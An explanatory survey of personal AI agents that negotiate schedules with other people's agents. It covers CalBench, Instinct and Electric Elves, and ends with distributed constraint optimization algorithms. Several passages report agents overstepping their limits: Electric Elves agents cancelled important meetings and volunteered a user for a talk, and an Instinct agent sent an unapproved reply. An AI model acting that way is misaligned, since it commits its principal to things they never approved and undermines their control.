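# AI agents that coordinate with other people's agents under private and changing constraints

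## One agent per person: the setting and its terms

A personal AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for one person. It reads that person's email and calendar, books hotels, cancels subscriptions and writes to other people. Many everyday tasks need other people's agreement. A dinner needs a date that suits the guests, flatmates have to divide a bill, and friends going to a concert together have to agree on a price and a row. When everyone involved has an agent, the agents can work out these agreements, but each works for a different person and has information that the others lack. Computer scientists have studied versions of this problem since the 1990s, mostly through meeting scheduling, and it reached consumer products in 2026.

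The person an agent acts for is its *principal*. An agent that represents one principal in dealings with others is a *delegate*. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford test of how well language models schedule meetings with one another, uses "delegate" in this sense. Its assistant has access to a person's calendar, inbox and preferences, and has to act for that person without exposing the whole calendar. Another person's agent, with which the delegate must reach agreement, is its *counterpart*. When Ana's agent deals with Ben's agent, each is its own principal's delegate and the other's counterpart.

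The problem represents a principal's preferences as numbers. A *cost* measures how much an outcome burdens one person, and lower is better. In CalBench, the cost of a time slot depends on what already fills it. A free slot has a cost of 0, while an errand that the agent would have to move has a cost of 1, 2 or 3, depending on the disruption. A *veto* is a constraint that rules out an outcome for one person. It counts as an infinite cost because no reduction in other people's costs can outweigh it. For example, Ana's agent should treat a flight she must catch as a veto and a yoga class she would rather not miss as a cost. People say "I can't do Thursday" in either case, which is one reason a principal's preferences are hard to learn.

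A *protocol* is the set of rules that determine which messages agents may send, in what order, and when an agreement is binding. CalBench uses a simple protocol for each new meeting. The agents first exchange non-binding messages, which economists call cheap talk. Agents outside the meeting may then move older appointments that are in the way, if they have received a message. Finally, each participant's agent submits its decision separately, and the meeting stands only if all of them have entered it in the same slot and every earlier meeting still matches across calendars. An agent can therefore agree to Tuesday in its messages but enter Wednesday, in which case the meeting fails.

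Engineers also use "protocol" for the technical conventions by which agents communicate with users and each other, as in Rosenberg and Jennings's *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols* (2025). Everything else depends on these conventions. In an example from MIT Media Lab's *levels of agentic coordination*, two friends' agents arrange to buy tickets in the same section at the same time, which works only if both agents use the same protocol. But a common message format does not determine who may make an offer or whether a "yes" can be withdrawn.

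### A meeting of three people

Ana, Ben and Chloe need to meet on one of four days. Each has a delegate with access to one row of this table.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 2 | 5 | veto |
| Ben | veto | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Chloe | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **Total** | impossible | 7 | 9 | impossible |

Ben vetoes Monday and Ana vetoes Thursday. The three people's penalties add up to 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 for Tuesday and 5 + 1 + 3 = 9 for Wednesday, so Tuesday is the *optimal schedule*, meaning the best joint outcome that a solver with everyone's private data would find. Zou and colleagues compute the same kind of reference result for their test, using a constraint solver that has access to all the calendars.

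No delegate can tell from its own row that Tuesday is the best day for the group. Monday is Ana's best day and Thursday is Ben's. Chloe's row contains no veto, so her delegate cannot tell from it that two of the four days are impossible. Two rows are not enough either. Combining Ana's and Ben's rows leaves Tuesday and Wednesday tied at 6. Combining Ana's and Chloe's puts Monday first, which Ben cannot make, and combining Ben's and Chloe's puts Thursday first, which Ana cannot make. The delegates therefore have to share something from each of the three rows, though not necessarily the whole row.

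The totals also assume that a 4 from Ben means as much as a 4 from Ana. If Ben's delegate used a scale twice as large, his Tuesday would count 8 and his Wednesday 2, and Wednesday would win with a total of 10 to Tuesday's 11, even though nothing about Ben's week had changed. The way a number is written can also affect how a language model treats it. In pilot runs of CalBench, the models often treated costs of 1, 2 and 3 as roughly alike, so Zou and colleagues displayed them to the agents as 1, 10 and 100 and converted them back for scoring.

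Costs and vetoes can also change midway. Suppose the three have settled on Tuesday, but a client then claims Chloe's whole day, leaving only Wednesday. Ana's burden rises from 2 to 5 and Ben's falls from 4 to 1, so Ana has reason to want the first agreement to be binding, while Ben has reason to want it open to change.

### Why nobody can simply solve it

A scheduler with access to every calendar, such as an office assistant or a program with the same permissions, can solve the problem easily. It adds up the columns of the full table, picks Tuesday and writes it into all three diaries. Zou and colleagues observe that many tests of multi-agent systems reduce to this case, because one agent with the full state of the problem could often solve the task directly. Delegates cannot do this, because each lacks both the full information and authority over the others' principals. Even if Chloe's delegate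 obtained the whole table, it could only propose Tuesday, not write it into Ben's diary.

Ben's delegate could then decline Tuesday, even though Ben has no veto on that day. A veto means that Ben can't come, but the protocol also lets any participant block an outcome by refusing it, for good reasons or bad ones. Wednesday would cost Ben 1 instead of 4, so his delegate could turn Tuesday down in the hope of getting Wednesday. Ana's delegate would have no direct way to tell whether Ben was unable to come or merely preferred another day.

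A team of sub-agents has a different structure because all of them serve one principal. AI systems often divide one user's job among several agents, so that one searches for flights, for example, while another checks the calendar. These agents may hold different information and even produce conflicting plans, but the user can let them share everything and can overrule any of them. Hylak (2026) makes the same distinction in *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, which sets aside sub-agents and parallel coding sessions to discuss a person's agent talking with the agent of a boss or a wife. Those two agents have no common user who could settle a disagreement.

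The three people could instead hand their calendars to one scheduler that they all trust. Colleagues in a firm often do something similar when they share their free and busy hours. Zou and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a calendar cannot be disclosed without breaking the privacy conditions that make the task realistic. That is plausible for a client and a supplier, or for friends with different employers, but less so inside one office. Even there, shared calendars usually show that an hour is taken but not how much it would hurt to move what fills it. Ana's colleagues might see that her Wednesday is open without learning that it costs her 5.

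### From meeting agents to personal agents

The meeting agents of the 1990s each managed one person's calendar and exchanged possible times with other people's agents. Researchers defined the problem more exactly in the following decade. Zou and colleagues trace their approach to 2004 work by Maheswaran and colleagues, which described scheduling many events at once as distributed constraint optimization. In this kind of problem, each agent controls some of the variables, and the agents look for the joint choice with the lowest total cost. In the same year, Modi and Veloso studied what happens when a later and more important meeting displaces an earlier one. By 2006 other researchers were measuring how much private information such negotiations reveal. In CalBench's versions of the older methods, agents exchange typed messages with fixed meanings, such as a list of costs or the status of a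 proposed slot. This makes the exchange easy to analyse, but somebody first has to translate a person's circumstances into those messages.

Language models let a user describe a wish in a sentence and let two agents discuss it in ordinary language. Products followed in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in early September. On September 28 the startup Instinct announced that it had raised $1 billion at a valuation of $10 billion, and OpenAI released its personal agents, Dots, the next day, according to the chronology of 林 and 郑 in *没有App、14个人、免费用*, an analysis on a Chinese financial news site. They put Muse's installations in its first twelve days at an estimated 2.8 million. Instinct had 14 employees and, by a mid-September count, just over 100,000 users. The most detailed accounts of agents dealing with other people's agents nonetheless concern Instinct.

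### What the products offer

Instinct has no app of its own. 虎嗅网's *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026), an interview with the company's founder, Noah Shinn, describes an agent with its own phone number, email address and cloud computer. Users text it, call it or forward mail to it, and it books trips, buys goods and coordinates meetings. Most of these tasks involve dealing with shops, airlines and people, but a feature called the Trusted Person Network lets one user's agent coordinate plans directly with a friend's agent and share files and spreadsheets. 林 and 郑 report that the company opened this feature to all its users in mid-September. Dotson (2026), in *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation*, adds that the network extends to coworkers and is meant to organise schedules and sort out the preferences of a larger group. In late September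 the company also announced group chats, in which several users' agents work in one conversation.

Users have to add their friends' agents by hand, and the network connects Instinct users only to one another. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all used Instinct, one company would therefore operate all three delegates and handle the data of all three principals. Ana's calendar would be private from Ben, but the company would control that separation and could change it. A shared standard could make users less dependent on a single company. Google started one in 2025, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). The Linux Foundation now runs it, and more than 150 organisations have joined, by 林 and 郑's count. Meta is also promoting an open standard, and is working with partners such as Walmart and Stripe on rules for exchanges between agents and merchants.

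Shinn, the founder, says the Trusted Person Network has handled more than 300,000 coordinations. What counts as a coordination is unclear from the figure. It could be a dinner date settled among five people or a single forwarded file.

Tencent is testing a similar feature in WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, that lets a user's assistant talk to a friend's assistant to draft messages, pass on replies and coordinate arrangements. 林 and 郑 note that the user still has to confirm every step, so the assistants relay and suggest but do not yet negotiate by themselves. The startup Folk advertises agents that work with friends' agents to match schedules and plan trips, with consent required from both sides. These are descriptions of what users can have arranged, not evidence that the agents would find Tuesday in the table above, or do so without revealing Ana's reasons for avoiding Wednesday.

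### What users report

Two posts on X in September 2026, both of which Hylak reproduces, became the best-known accounts of Instinct agents contacting each other. On September 19, Aaron Via wrote that he had asked his Instinct to ask his sister's Instinct for her Netflix code, and joked that he would never have to talk to his family again. "Code" could mean her password or a one-time login code. The post drew more than a million views, but it is evidence only of a request. It is not known whether his sister's agent handed over the code or checked with her first.

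Four days earlier, Luba Yudasina wrote that she had told her Instinct to contact her boyfriend's Instinct to plan a surprise. She also shared a text that his agent apparently sent him afterward, but her words don't make clear how much he learned about the surprise.

Both are anecdotes told for laughs by people with no reason to record the details, so they cannot show how often such things happen. But they involve conflicts that the scheduling case does not, since Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's delegates look for an outcome that all three principals need. Via's agent was trying to get something that belonged to the sister, whose agent had nothing to negotiate and only had to decide whether she would want to share it. Yudasina needed her boyfriend's agent to keep quiet, but it was his delegate, and most principals would expect their delegate to tell them about an approach from outside. Hylak argues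 from such cases that fixed access permissions will not be enough for security and that agents will have to understand social conventions.

Bhatia (2026) gives a longer first-hand account in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*. He let the agent, Instinct, handle his mail, chase missing airline points and shortlist hotels for his bachelor trip, and was impressed with most of it. But it sent a company's press representative a reply that he was still working on and had not approved. The recipient was human and no harm came of it, and Bhatia has since told the agent always to ask permission. In a negotiation, the same mistake could send a counterpart an acceptance that the principal never approved.

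## Learning what the principal wants and when to ask

In the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, every delegate began with a complete row of costs, and CalBench also gives its agents their costs. Real principals have no such row ready, so a delegate has to build one from the principal's stated rules, past behaviour and answers to questions.

Users can easily state a veto as a rule, such as "nothing over lunch", and a program can obey it exactly. It is harder for them to state how bad one inconvenience is compared with another. Few people could say whether moving a dentist's appointment is twice or five times as bad as an 8 a.m. call, and their answer may be different next month. Kozierok and Maes (1992), in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, therefore rejected the two usual ways of giving an assistant knowledge of its user, which were to have either an engineer or the user program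 it in. Their program watched how its user handled invitations and learned to imitate that.

### Learning from the calendar

Kozierok and Maes's agent stored each invitation with the user's response, such as accepting, declining or asking for another time. It described each situation using 32 features of the meeting, any conflicting meetings and the user's day and week. When a new invitation arrived, the agent found the five most similar situations in its memory and predicted the response from those, giving closer matches more weight. If the prediction was wrong, the user could tell the agent that it had given the topic or a participant too much or too little importance, and the agent adjusted that rating.

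The agent also used these predictions to score possible times for a new meeting. It treated each time as an invitation, predicted the user's response and converted the result to a score from 0 to 100. The score depended on both how favourable the predicted response was and how strongly the agent predicted it, so it mixed up preference with certainty. A slot that Ana would certainly but reluctantly accept could score higher than one she would probably be delighted with.

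Kozierok and Maes tested the agents only on simulated data, for an imaginary group of a professor, her director and six students. The first five predictions for each person were essentially random. Errors then became much rarer over several simulated months, and the agents' confidence stayed low for most of their wrong predictions. But the researchers had made up these people's habits, which were probably more regular than those of real people.

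From June 1991, a secretary managed a faculty member's meetings with the Calendar Apprentice (CAP), an assistant built by Tom Mitchell and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. CAP learned decision trees, which are sequences of simple tests on facts such as who is attending, from the calendar and used them to suggest each meeting's place, length, day and starting time. On 1,685 entries from Mitchell's own calendar, it predicted the location correctly 64% of the time, and a different learning algorithm later reached 75% on the same data. That accuracy is useful when a secretary checks the suggestions, but an agent that made commitments to outsiders with the same accuracy would get 25% to 36% of them wrong.

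In the 2000s, the research institute SRI International worked on a harder case with its Personalized Time Manager (PTIME), part of a larger assistant called CALO (Berry, Albright and colleagues, 2006, *Conflict Negotiation Among Personal Calendar Agents*). Often no time satisfies everything the organiser asked for, and somebody has to decide whether to shorten the meeting, hold it later or leave someone out. *A Preference Model for Over-Constrained Meeting Requests* (Berry, Gervasio and colleagues) presents a model of how a user makes such trade-offs, with starting values taken from a procedure for eliciting the user's preferences. The model uses a second-order Choquet integral, which, unlike an ordinary weighted sum, has a weight for each pair of drawbacks as well as for each drawback. It can therefore express that Ana minds a late meeting a little and a missing colleague a little, but minds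 the two together a great deal.

It is hard to say how accurately PTIME learned. Part of the reason, as Berry, Donneau-Golencer and colleagues (2009) explain in *Evaluating user-adaptive systems*, is that a test of learning needs plenty of data from people doing their real work, and such data are hard to collect before the system is fully working and deployed. The same problem affects any new delegate, which knows least about its principal in the first weeks.

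### What a question is worth

Since predictions are sometimes wrong, a delegate has to decide when to rely on them. Kozierok and Maes let the user set two confidence thresholds, one above which the agent would show its prediction and a second, probably higher, above which it could act without checking with the user. A small calculation shows where to set these thresholds.

Suppose Ben's delegate has a meeting offer and can accept it, ask Ben or let it pass. A correct commitment earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 20 and no commitment earns 0. Asking loses 3 points, mostly for Ben's time and attention. Ben always answers, and always correctly. If the delegate has confidence *p* that Ben wants the meeting, accepting earns 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) on average. Asking earns 10*p* − 3 on average, because the delegate then accepts only if Ben wants the meeting.

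| Confidence | Accept at once | Ask first | Let it pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −14 | −1 | 0 |
| 50% | −5 | 2 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 85% | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 6.5 | 0 |

The delegate should accept an offer at once if the probability that the principal would say yes is above 85%, and ask the principal if it is between 30% and 85%. Below 30%, it should let the offer pass without asking, because the principal is too likely to say no.

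The value of a correct commitment does not affect the upper threshold, because Ben gets the 10 whether or not his delegate asks first. A question only helps by preventing mistakes. It is worth asking when the chance of a mistake times the resulting loss is greater than the loss from asking, here when (1 − *p*) × 20 is more than 3. If the loss from a mistake were 100, the threshold would rise to 97%. If it were 3 or less, the delegate should never ask when it could accept.

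With the numbers above, Bhatia's rule that his agent must always ask permission costs more than it saves. Over a hundred decisions at 95% confidence, the questions would cost 300 and prevent five mistakes that together cost 100. The rule is worthwhile if he puts the cost of each mistake at 100, or if he has no reason to believe the 95%.

The second condition matters because the calculation needs a true probability, and a program's confidence score may not be one. Kozierok and Maes based their agent's score on how much closer the best matching case was than the nearest case with a different response, and on how many of the five cases agreed. A score of 0.8 on that scale does not mean the agent is right four times in five. They intended to show users a plot of the agent's past scores against whether each prediction was correct, so that users could choose their thresholds from its record. When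 a language model outputs "90% sure", that figure needs the same check against the model's record with this particular principal.

Delay also makes asking less valuable. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone else takes the slot while Ben's delegate waits for his answer. At 80% confidence, asking is now worth 0.8 × 8 − 3 = 3.4, which is less than the 4 from accepting at once, and the upper threshold falls from 85% to about 77%. The range of confidence in which asking is best shrinks as the risk grows, and disappears once the chance of losing the slot passes 55%.

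The delegate may also be able to request that the counterpart hold the slot. At 80% confidence, a hold that removed the risk would be worthwhile if it reduced the value of asking by less than 1, because asking would then be worth more than 4 again. However, the counterpart's principal would have to keep the time free while waiting.

### The Electric Elves

Researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute encountered all of these problems in a working office. Their system, Electric Elves, ran around the clock from June to December 2000 and gave each participant an agent called Friday. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes how each Friday tracked its user's whereabouts through the calendar, a satellite positioning device, infrared signals inside the building and activity on the user's computer. If the user seemed unlikely to reach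 a meeting in time, the agent asked whether to cancel it, delay it or let it go ahead without the user. It then told the other participants' agents. The Fridays also ordered lunch and held auctions to choose who would present at the weekly research meeting.

The first version learned in the same way as CAP. At each decision, Friday recorded about a dozen facts and asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. It built one decision tree for what to do and another for when to ask. Early tests went well, but if Friday asked a question based on the second tree and the user did not answer, it waited indefinitely while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The researchers then had Friday act on the first tree if the user did not answer within five minutes.

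*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) lists four agent failures. Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples. Pynadath's agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose. Another agent delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Tambe's agent also volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give, after both a faulty generalisation and a time-out.

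Better learning would have helped with some of these problems, but the agent that made almost 50 delays was applying a learned rule correctly. Each five-minute delay made sense for a user who was running slightly late. The rule did not account for the people waiting, or for how much better one long delay would have been for everyone than dozens of short ones. The time limit had a different fault. It let the agent decide after five minutes, however serious a mistake would be, even though an agent that had asked because it was unsure was still just as unsure.

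### Handing control back and forth

The researchers replaced the fixed rules with what they called transfer-of-control strategies. Each is a planned sequence of steps in which the agent can give the decision to the user, take it back, or change the arrangement with the other participants to gain time. For example, the agent might ask the user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if no answer comes, ask again, and finally decide for itself. Scerri and colleagues use the term *adjustable autonomy* for an agent's ability to vary how much it decides alone.

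They compare strategies by expected value. Let *Q*(*t*) be the quality of the decision made by whoever is in control at time *t*, *W*(*t*) the cost of having kept everybody waiting until then, and *P*(*t*) the probability density of a decision arriving at that moment. Without a postponement, a strategy's value is

∫ *P*(*t*) × (*Q*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)) d*t*

Postponing has its own drawbacks but slows the growth of *W*. It helps most when the user is moderately likely to answer, because a user who is about to reply does not need the extra time and one who is out of reach will not use it. The agent should take the decision back once the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the benefit of relying on the user's judgement instead of its own.

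The researchers filled in the formula with rough estimates from the office. Users took an average of about five minutes to reply at their workstation, an hour on a handheld device, and two days when asked to give a presentation. For a small meeting with the user in the office, deciding alone had a value of 14.8, asking and waiting indefinitely −277, and asking and later taking the decision back 41.9. For a large meeting that a user away from the department would attend only passively, asking first and deciding alone both had a value of 14.6, so asking had no advantage. No fixed rule about when to ask would have suited both cases.

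To choose among strategies as circumstances changed, Friday used a Markov decision process, which lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probabilities and rewards of what follows, so that an algorithm can compute the best action for every situation in advance. The model for each meeting had 2,800 situations. In an example from Chalupsky and colleagues, Friday asks an absent user five minutes before the meeting, waits when the starting time arrives, and postpones the meeting by 15 minutes if the user is still missing five minutes later. Each further postponement carried a larger penalty than the last, and the model ruled out a fourth postponement.

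Scerri and colleagues report that the agents never repeated any of the four failures after the change. Over seven months, the system monitored nearly 700 meetings for ten users. About half of most users' meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of the delays on their own. In most of the remaining mistakes, the agent asked the user a few minutes too early. These results are good evidence that the new method avoided the known failures, but weaker evidence that it made the best decisions, because several of the users had designed the system, there was no comparison group, and Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that subjective feedback made it hard to tell whether a decision was optimal.

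Some users also changed their habits to suit the agents. They came to meetings a minute or two early so that their Friday wouldn't decide they were late and postpone the meeting. Others felt they had less privacy because the agents posted users' locations on a web page.

In *Electric Elves* (2008), subtitled "What went wrong and why", Tambe, Bowring and colleagues later drew lessons from their own project's problems about autonomy, privacy and the social norms of an office. According to the paper's opening, the project had set out to study coordination among software agents, and these other issues came up unexpectedly. Coordination was perhaps easier there than it would be between Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's delegates, because the Fridays belonged to one research group and their designers had them maximise the value to the whole team. A delegate with a single principal has no such built-in reason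 to count the time that other people spend waiting.

### Vetoes that nobody states

Some users wanted firmer guarantees than an expected-value calculation could give, so the researchers let them impose constraints. A user could forbid Friday from moving a meeting to lunchtime, or from acting alone while the user was in the office and certain to answer. Friday treated these bans as absolute. If noon was forbidden, for example, it could not postpone an 11:45 meeting by 15 minutes. It also ruled out earlier steps that might leave it with no permitted action. A delegate should treat vetoes this way, but the method covers only vetoes that someone has entered.

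People leave out many constraints because they seem too obvious to mention. Tambe presumably never thought to tell his agent not to cancel on the division director. Suppose Ben cannot meet on Mondays because he looks after his father. He has never put this in his calendar, since everyone he works with knows. His delegate sees that Monday is empty and gives it a cost of 0. In the table for the three friends, Monday's total is then 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, far better than Tuesday's 7. The delegates would quickly agree on Monday, and even a perfect solver with all three rows would choose it.

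Ben's past behaviour may not reveal the problem either. His colleagues never propose Mondays, so his calendar contains no refusals to learn from. Kozierok and Maes's method offers some protection by lowering the agent's confidence when few remembered situations resemble the new one. But a free Monday looks much like a free Tuesday unless the method gives the day of the week a lot of weight, and none of the 32 features would record the father. A language model can use general knowledge about how people live to guess that Ben does not want a meeting at three in the morning, but that knowledge doesn't include what he does on Mondays.

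The rule for asking fails here too, since a delegate that does not suspect a veto will be well above 85% confident. The delegate can treat some absences as evidence, such as Ben not having had a single Monday meeting in a year. It can also ask before making a kind of commitment for the first time, even if it has no particular doubt. And it can ask about many cases at once. Suppose ten hours that look free in Ben's week each have a 2% chance of an unstated veto, and his delegate will eventually book all of them. Asking about one hour would cost 3 and prevent an expected loss of 0.4. Asking once which of the ten are really free would also cost 3, but would prevent an expected loss of 4.

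## Solving the shared problem with distributed constraint optimization

Suppose the delegates have learned their principals' preferences well, so that the rows for Ana, Ben and Chloe are correct. They still have to work out that Tuesday is the best day, although none of them has the whole table. Computer scientists have methods that are guaranteed to find the optimal schedule in this situation, provided every agent follows the same procedure and reports its costs honestly.

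In 1992, Makoto Yokoo and colleagues began with a simpler version, the *distributed constraint satisfaction problem*, which has vetoes but no costs. Each agent controls one or more variables and picks a value for each from a fixed list. Constraints forbid certain combinations of values, and a solution is any choice of values that breaks none of them. For the three friends, Tuesday and Wednesday are both solutions, and neither counts as better than the other.

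A *distributed constraint optimization problem* (DCOP) adds the costs. Fioretto, Pontelli and Yeoh (2016), in *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications*, define it by five components:

- a finite set of agents, **A**
- a finite set of variables, **X**
- a domain for each variable, meaning the finite list of values it can take, **D**
- a set of cost functions, **F**, each of which depends on some of the variables and returns either a number or ⊥, the mark of a forbidden combination
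- an ownership function, *α*, which assigns every variable to the agent that controls it

Adding any number to ⊥ gives ⊥, so it works like a veto. The agents look for the complete assignment of values *σ* with the lowest total cost:

*σ*\* = argmin Σ *fᵢ*(*σᵢ*)

Here *σᵢ* is the part of the assignment on which the cost function *fᵢ* depends. An agent knows only cost functions that involve at least one of its own variables. It exchanges messages only with its neighbours, the agents whose variables appear in the same cost functions as its own. Finding the best assignment is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly for every large problem.

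In the three friends' DCOP, each delegate controls one variable, the day it enters in its principal's calendar. Each row of the table is a cost function of one variable. Another cost function returns 0 if all three days match and an infinite cost if they differ. *Utilitarian Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (Savaux, Vion and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with the same structure, in which students from Paris, Berlin and Brussels choose London, Madrid or Rome as a meeting place. London is cheapest, at 70 + 120 + 40 = 230 dollars. The paper also shows how to replace the infinite cost of disagreement with a finite one, equal to the reward a participant expects from the meeting, so that the agents can conclude that a meeting is not worth its cost.

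### Three ways to encode a meeting

A real week has many meetings of different lengths, with overlapping groups of people. *Taking DCOP to the Real World* (Maheswaran, Tambe and colleagues, 2004) describes each meeting by its length, the people it requires and its value to each of them. Each person also puts a value on keeping each time slot free. The best schedule maximizes the total value of the meetings minus the value of the free time they use. A person can veto a slot by valuing it above any meeting.

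Maheswaran and colleagues give three ways to encode such a week as a DCOP, all of which lead to the same optimal schedule. The encodings differ in what a variable represents, and therefore in who makes each decision.

| A variable stands for | Variables for the three friends | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| One time slot in one person's calendar | 12 | That person's delegate |
| A meeting | 1 | The delegate of one participant |
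| One person's private copy of a meeting | 3 | That person's delegate |

Using one variable per meeting keeps the problem small but gives the delegate that owns the variable a lot of power. If Ana's delegate owned it, that delegate would need Ben's and Chloe's costs and authority over their calendars, which would make it much like the trusted scheduler the friends do not have. *Terrarium* (2025), a test environment for language-model agents, divides authority similarly, with each agent scheduling only the meetings it owns.

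Private copies suit delegates better. Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's delegates each set a start time for the same meeting, and each keeps its principal's valuations on links between its own variables. The links between different people's copies contain only a large penalty for choosing different times. The penalty must exceed anything the participants could gain from a meeting on which they disagree. Calculating it requires knowing the highest value anyone places on a meeting, which may be private, so Maheswaran and colleagues use a system-wide upper limit.

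This division of authority slows the search. In a small test with two agents, two meetings and eight time slots, the search took 14 cycles with one variable per meeting, 97 with private copies, and 8,450 with one variable per time slot. In each cycle, every agent reads its messages, does its calculations and sends new messages.

### Searching by trial and error

Yokoo and colleagues' *asynchronous backtracking* solves the version of the problem that has only vetoes. The agents have a fixed order of priority. Each picks a value and sends it to the lower-priority agents that share a constraint with it. If an agent has no value compatible with the choices of higher-priority agents, it replies with a "nogood", a message listing the combination that cannot work. An agent higher up then tries something else. The agents work at the same time, so some may briefly rely on choices that others have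 already abandoned.

The order of priority can determine the result. If Ana's delegate comes first and tries the days in her order of preference, it proposes Monday, receives a nogood from Ben's delegate and settles on Tuesday. If Ben's delegate comes first, it proposes Thursday, receives a nogood from Ana's delegate and settles on Wednesday. Both days satisfy every constraint, but the group's total cost is 2 higher on Wednesday.

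ADOPT extends this kind of search to costs and is guaranteed to find the optimum. The agents form a tree, passing their choices down and the resulting costs up. Each agent keeps a lower bound for every option, a figure that the true total cost cannot fall below. Agents act on these bounds instead of waiting until they are certain (Modi, Shen and colleagues, *ADOPT*, 2005).

Suppose Ana's delegate is at the top, Ben's is below it, and Chloe's is at the bottom. Ana's delegate starts with Monday, which has a lower bound of 0, and Ben's delegate reports a veto. Ana's delegate then tries Tuesday, with a bound of 2. Ben's cost of 4 raises this to 6, above Wednesday's bound of 5, so Ana's delegate may switch to Wednesday before it receives Chloe's cost for Tuesday. Ben's and Chloe's costs then raise Wednesday's bound to 9, so Ana's delegate returns to Tuesday, where Chloe's cost of 1 brings the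 total to 7. It can stop there because no other day can have a lower total.

### DPOP step by step

ADOPT may leave an option and come back to it several times, and every change requires messages. *A Scalable Method for Multiagent Constraint Optimization* (Petcu and Faltings, 2005) avoids this with DPOP (distributed pseudotree optimization procedure), which calculates the costs of all the relevant options in a single pass.

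It has three phases. First, the agents arrange the variables in a *pseudotree*, a tree in which any two variables that share a cost function lie on the same branch. Then, starting from the bottom, each agent sends its parent a table with the lowest cost its part of the tree can achieve for each choice made higher up. Finally, the agent at the top, the root, picks the best option and sends its choice down, and each agent below looks up its own best value. Petcu and Faltings maximise utility, but the steps are the same for minimising cost.

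For the three friends, the pseudotree can be a chain with Ana at the root, then Ben, then Chloe. Two constraints are enough, one requiring Ana's day to equal Ben's and one requiring Ben's to equal Chloe's.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe's delegate sends to Ben's | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben's own costs | veto | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **Ben's delegate sends to Ana's** | veto | 5 | 4 | 2 |
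| Ana's own costs | 0 | 2 | 5 | veto |
| **Total at the root** | veto | 7 | 9 | veto |

Chloe's day has to match Ben's, so her lowest possible cost for each day he might choose is her own cost for that day. Her delegate therefore sends (1, 1, 3, 2) to Ben's delegate, which adds his costs and sends (veto, 5, 4, 2) to Ana's. Ana's delegate adds her costs, gets (veto, 7, 9, veto) and picks Tuesday. It sends this choice to Ben's delegate, which passes it on to Chloe's. Once the chain is in place, the procedure takes four messages, but Ben's delegate sees Chloe's entire row of costs.

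The messages get longer when meetings share participants. Suppose Ana and Chloe also need a meeting without Ben, on a different day from the first. Chloe's costs now depend on both days, so her delegate has to send 4 × 4 = 16 numbers, one for each combination. If the chain stays the same, these numbers pass through Ben's delegate even though Ben is not invited to the second meeting.

The *induced width* of the pseudotree is the largest number of variables that any message has to cover. It is 1 for the single meeting and 2 with the second meeting added. If each variable has *d* possible values and the induced width is *w*, the largest message can contain *dʷ* numbers.

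### The price of an exact answer

ADOPT and DPOP both guarantee the optimum, but they differ in the number and size of their messages. ADOPT's messages are small, but in the worst case their number grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten variables with eight possible values each have 8¹⁰ combinations, more than a billion. For the same problem, DPOP would send only nine tables up the tree, but with an induced width of 5 the largest could have 8⁵ = 32,768 entries.

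More time slots make the tables larger. A five-day week, with each day running from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., has 100 half-hour slots. With an induced width of 3, the largest table would have a million entries, compared with 512 for eight slots.

Maheswaran and colleagues tested the ADOPT algorithm on simulated meetings in an office hierarchy. They expected it to finish within 100 cycles, as it had on abstract problems of similar size, but it took tens of thousands. They then made the tree shallower and, before the search began, had each agent send up the tree a bound on the best result its part could achieve. Together these changes made the search 10 to 100 times faster. ADOPT now finished in under 1,000 cycles when the problem was encoded with one variable per meeting. The encoding with private copies took about ten times as many cycles. Without the precomputed bounds, no test with private copies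 finished within 72,000 cycles.

The largest of these problems had 33 people and 12 meetings. Petcu and Faltings used DPOP with private copies to schedule 101 meetings among 200 people, again with eight time slots. DPOP needed 610 messages and 96 cycles. The largest message had 8⁶ (about 262,000) entries, compared with 512 in their smallest problem, which had 30 people and 14 meetings. They expected the largest tables to arise mostly between variables of the same agent, which must still calculate them but doesn't have to send them over the network.

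These results show that exact scheduling can work for a large organisation if each person has few meetings. The 200 people had 270 private copies in total, so the average person attended only 1.35 meetings. If each person had 15 meetings a week, many more decisions would be linked, and the induced width would probably be much higher. The two groups also generated different meetings, so their results do not show how much faster DPOP is than ADOPT on the same calendars.

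### Settling for a good schedule

Local methods need smaller calculations but don't guarantee the best assignment. In the *distributed stochastic algorithm* (DSA), each agent starts with a random value and sends it to its neighbours. It then repeatedly looks for a value that would lower the penalty from its constraints, given its neighbours' current choices, and decides partly at random whether to switch. The randomness keeps neighbours from always changing at once. The agents can stop after any number of rounds and use the best assignment they have found.

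They can get stuck. Suppose the three friends' delegates have all chosen Wednesday, with a total cost of 9. Tuesday would be better, but any delegate that moved to it alone would break the agreement and create an infinite cost, so all three have to move together. Some methods let groups of up to *k* agents change their values jointly, but here *k* would have to be 3, which means solving the whole problem at once.

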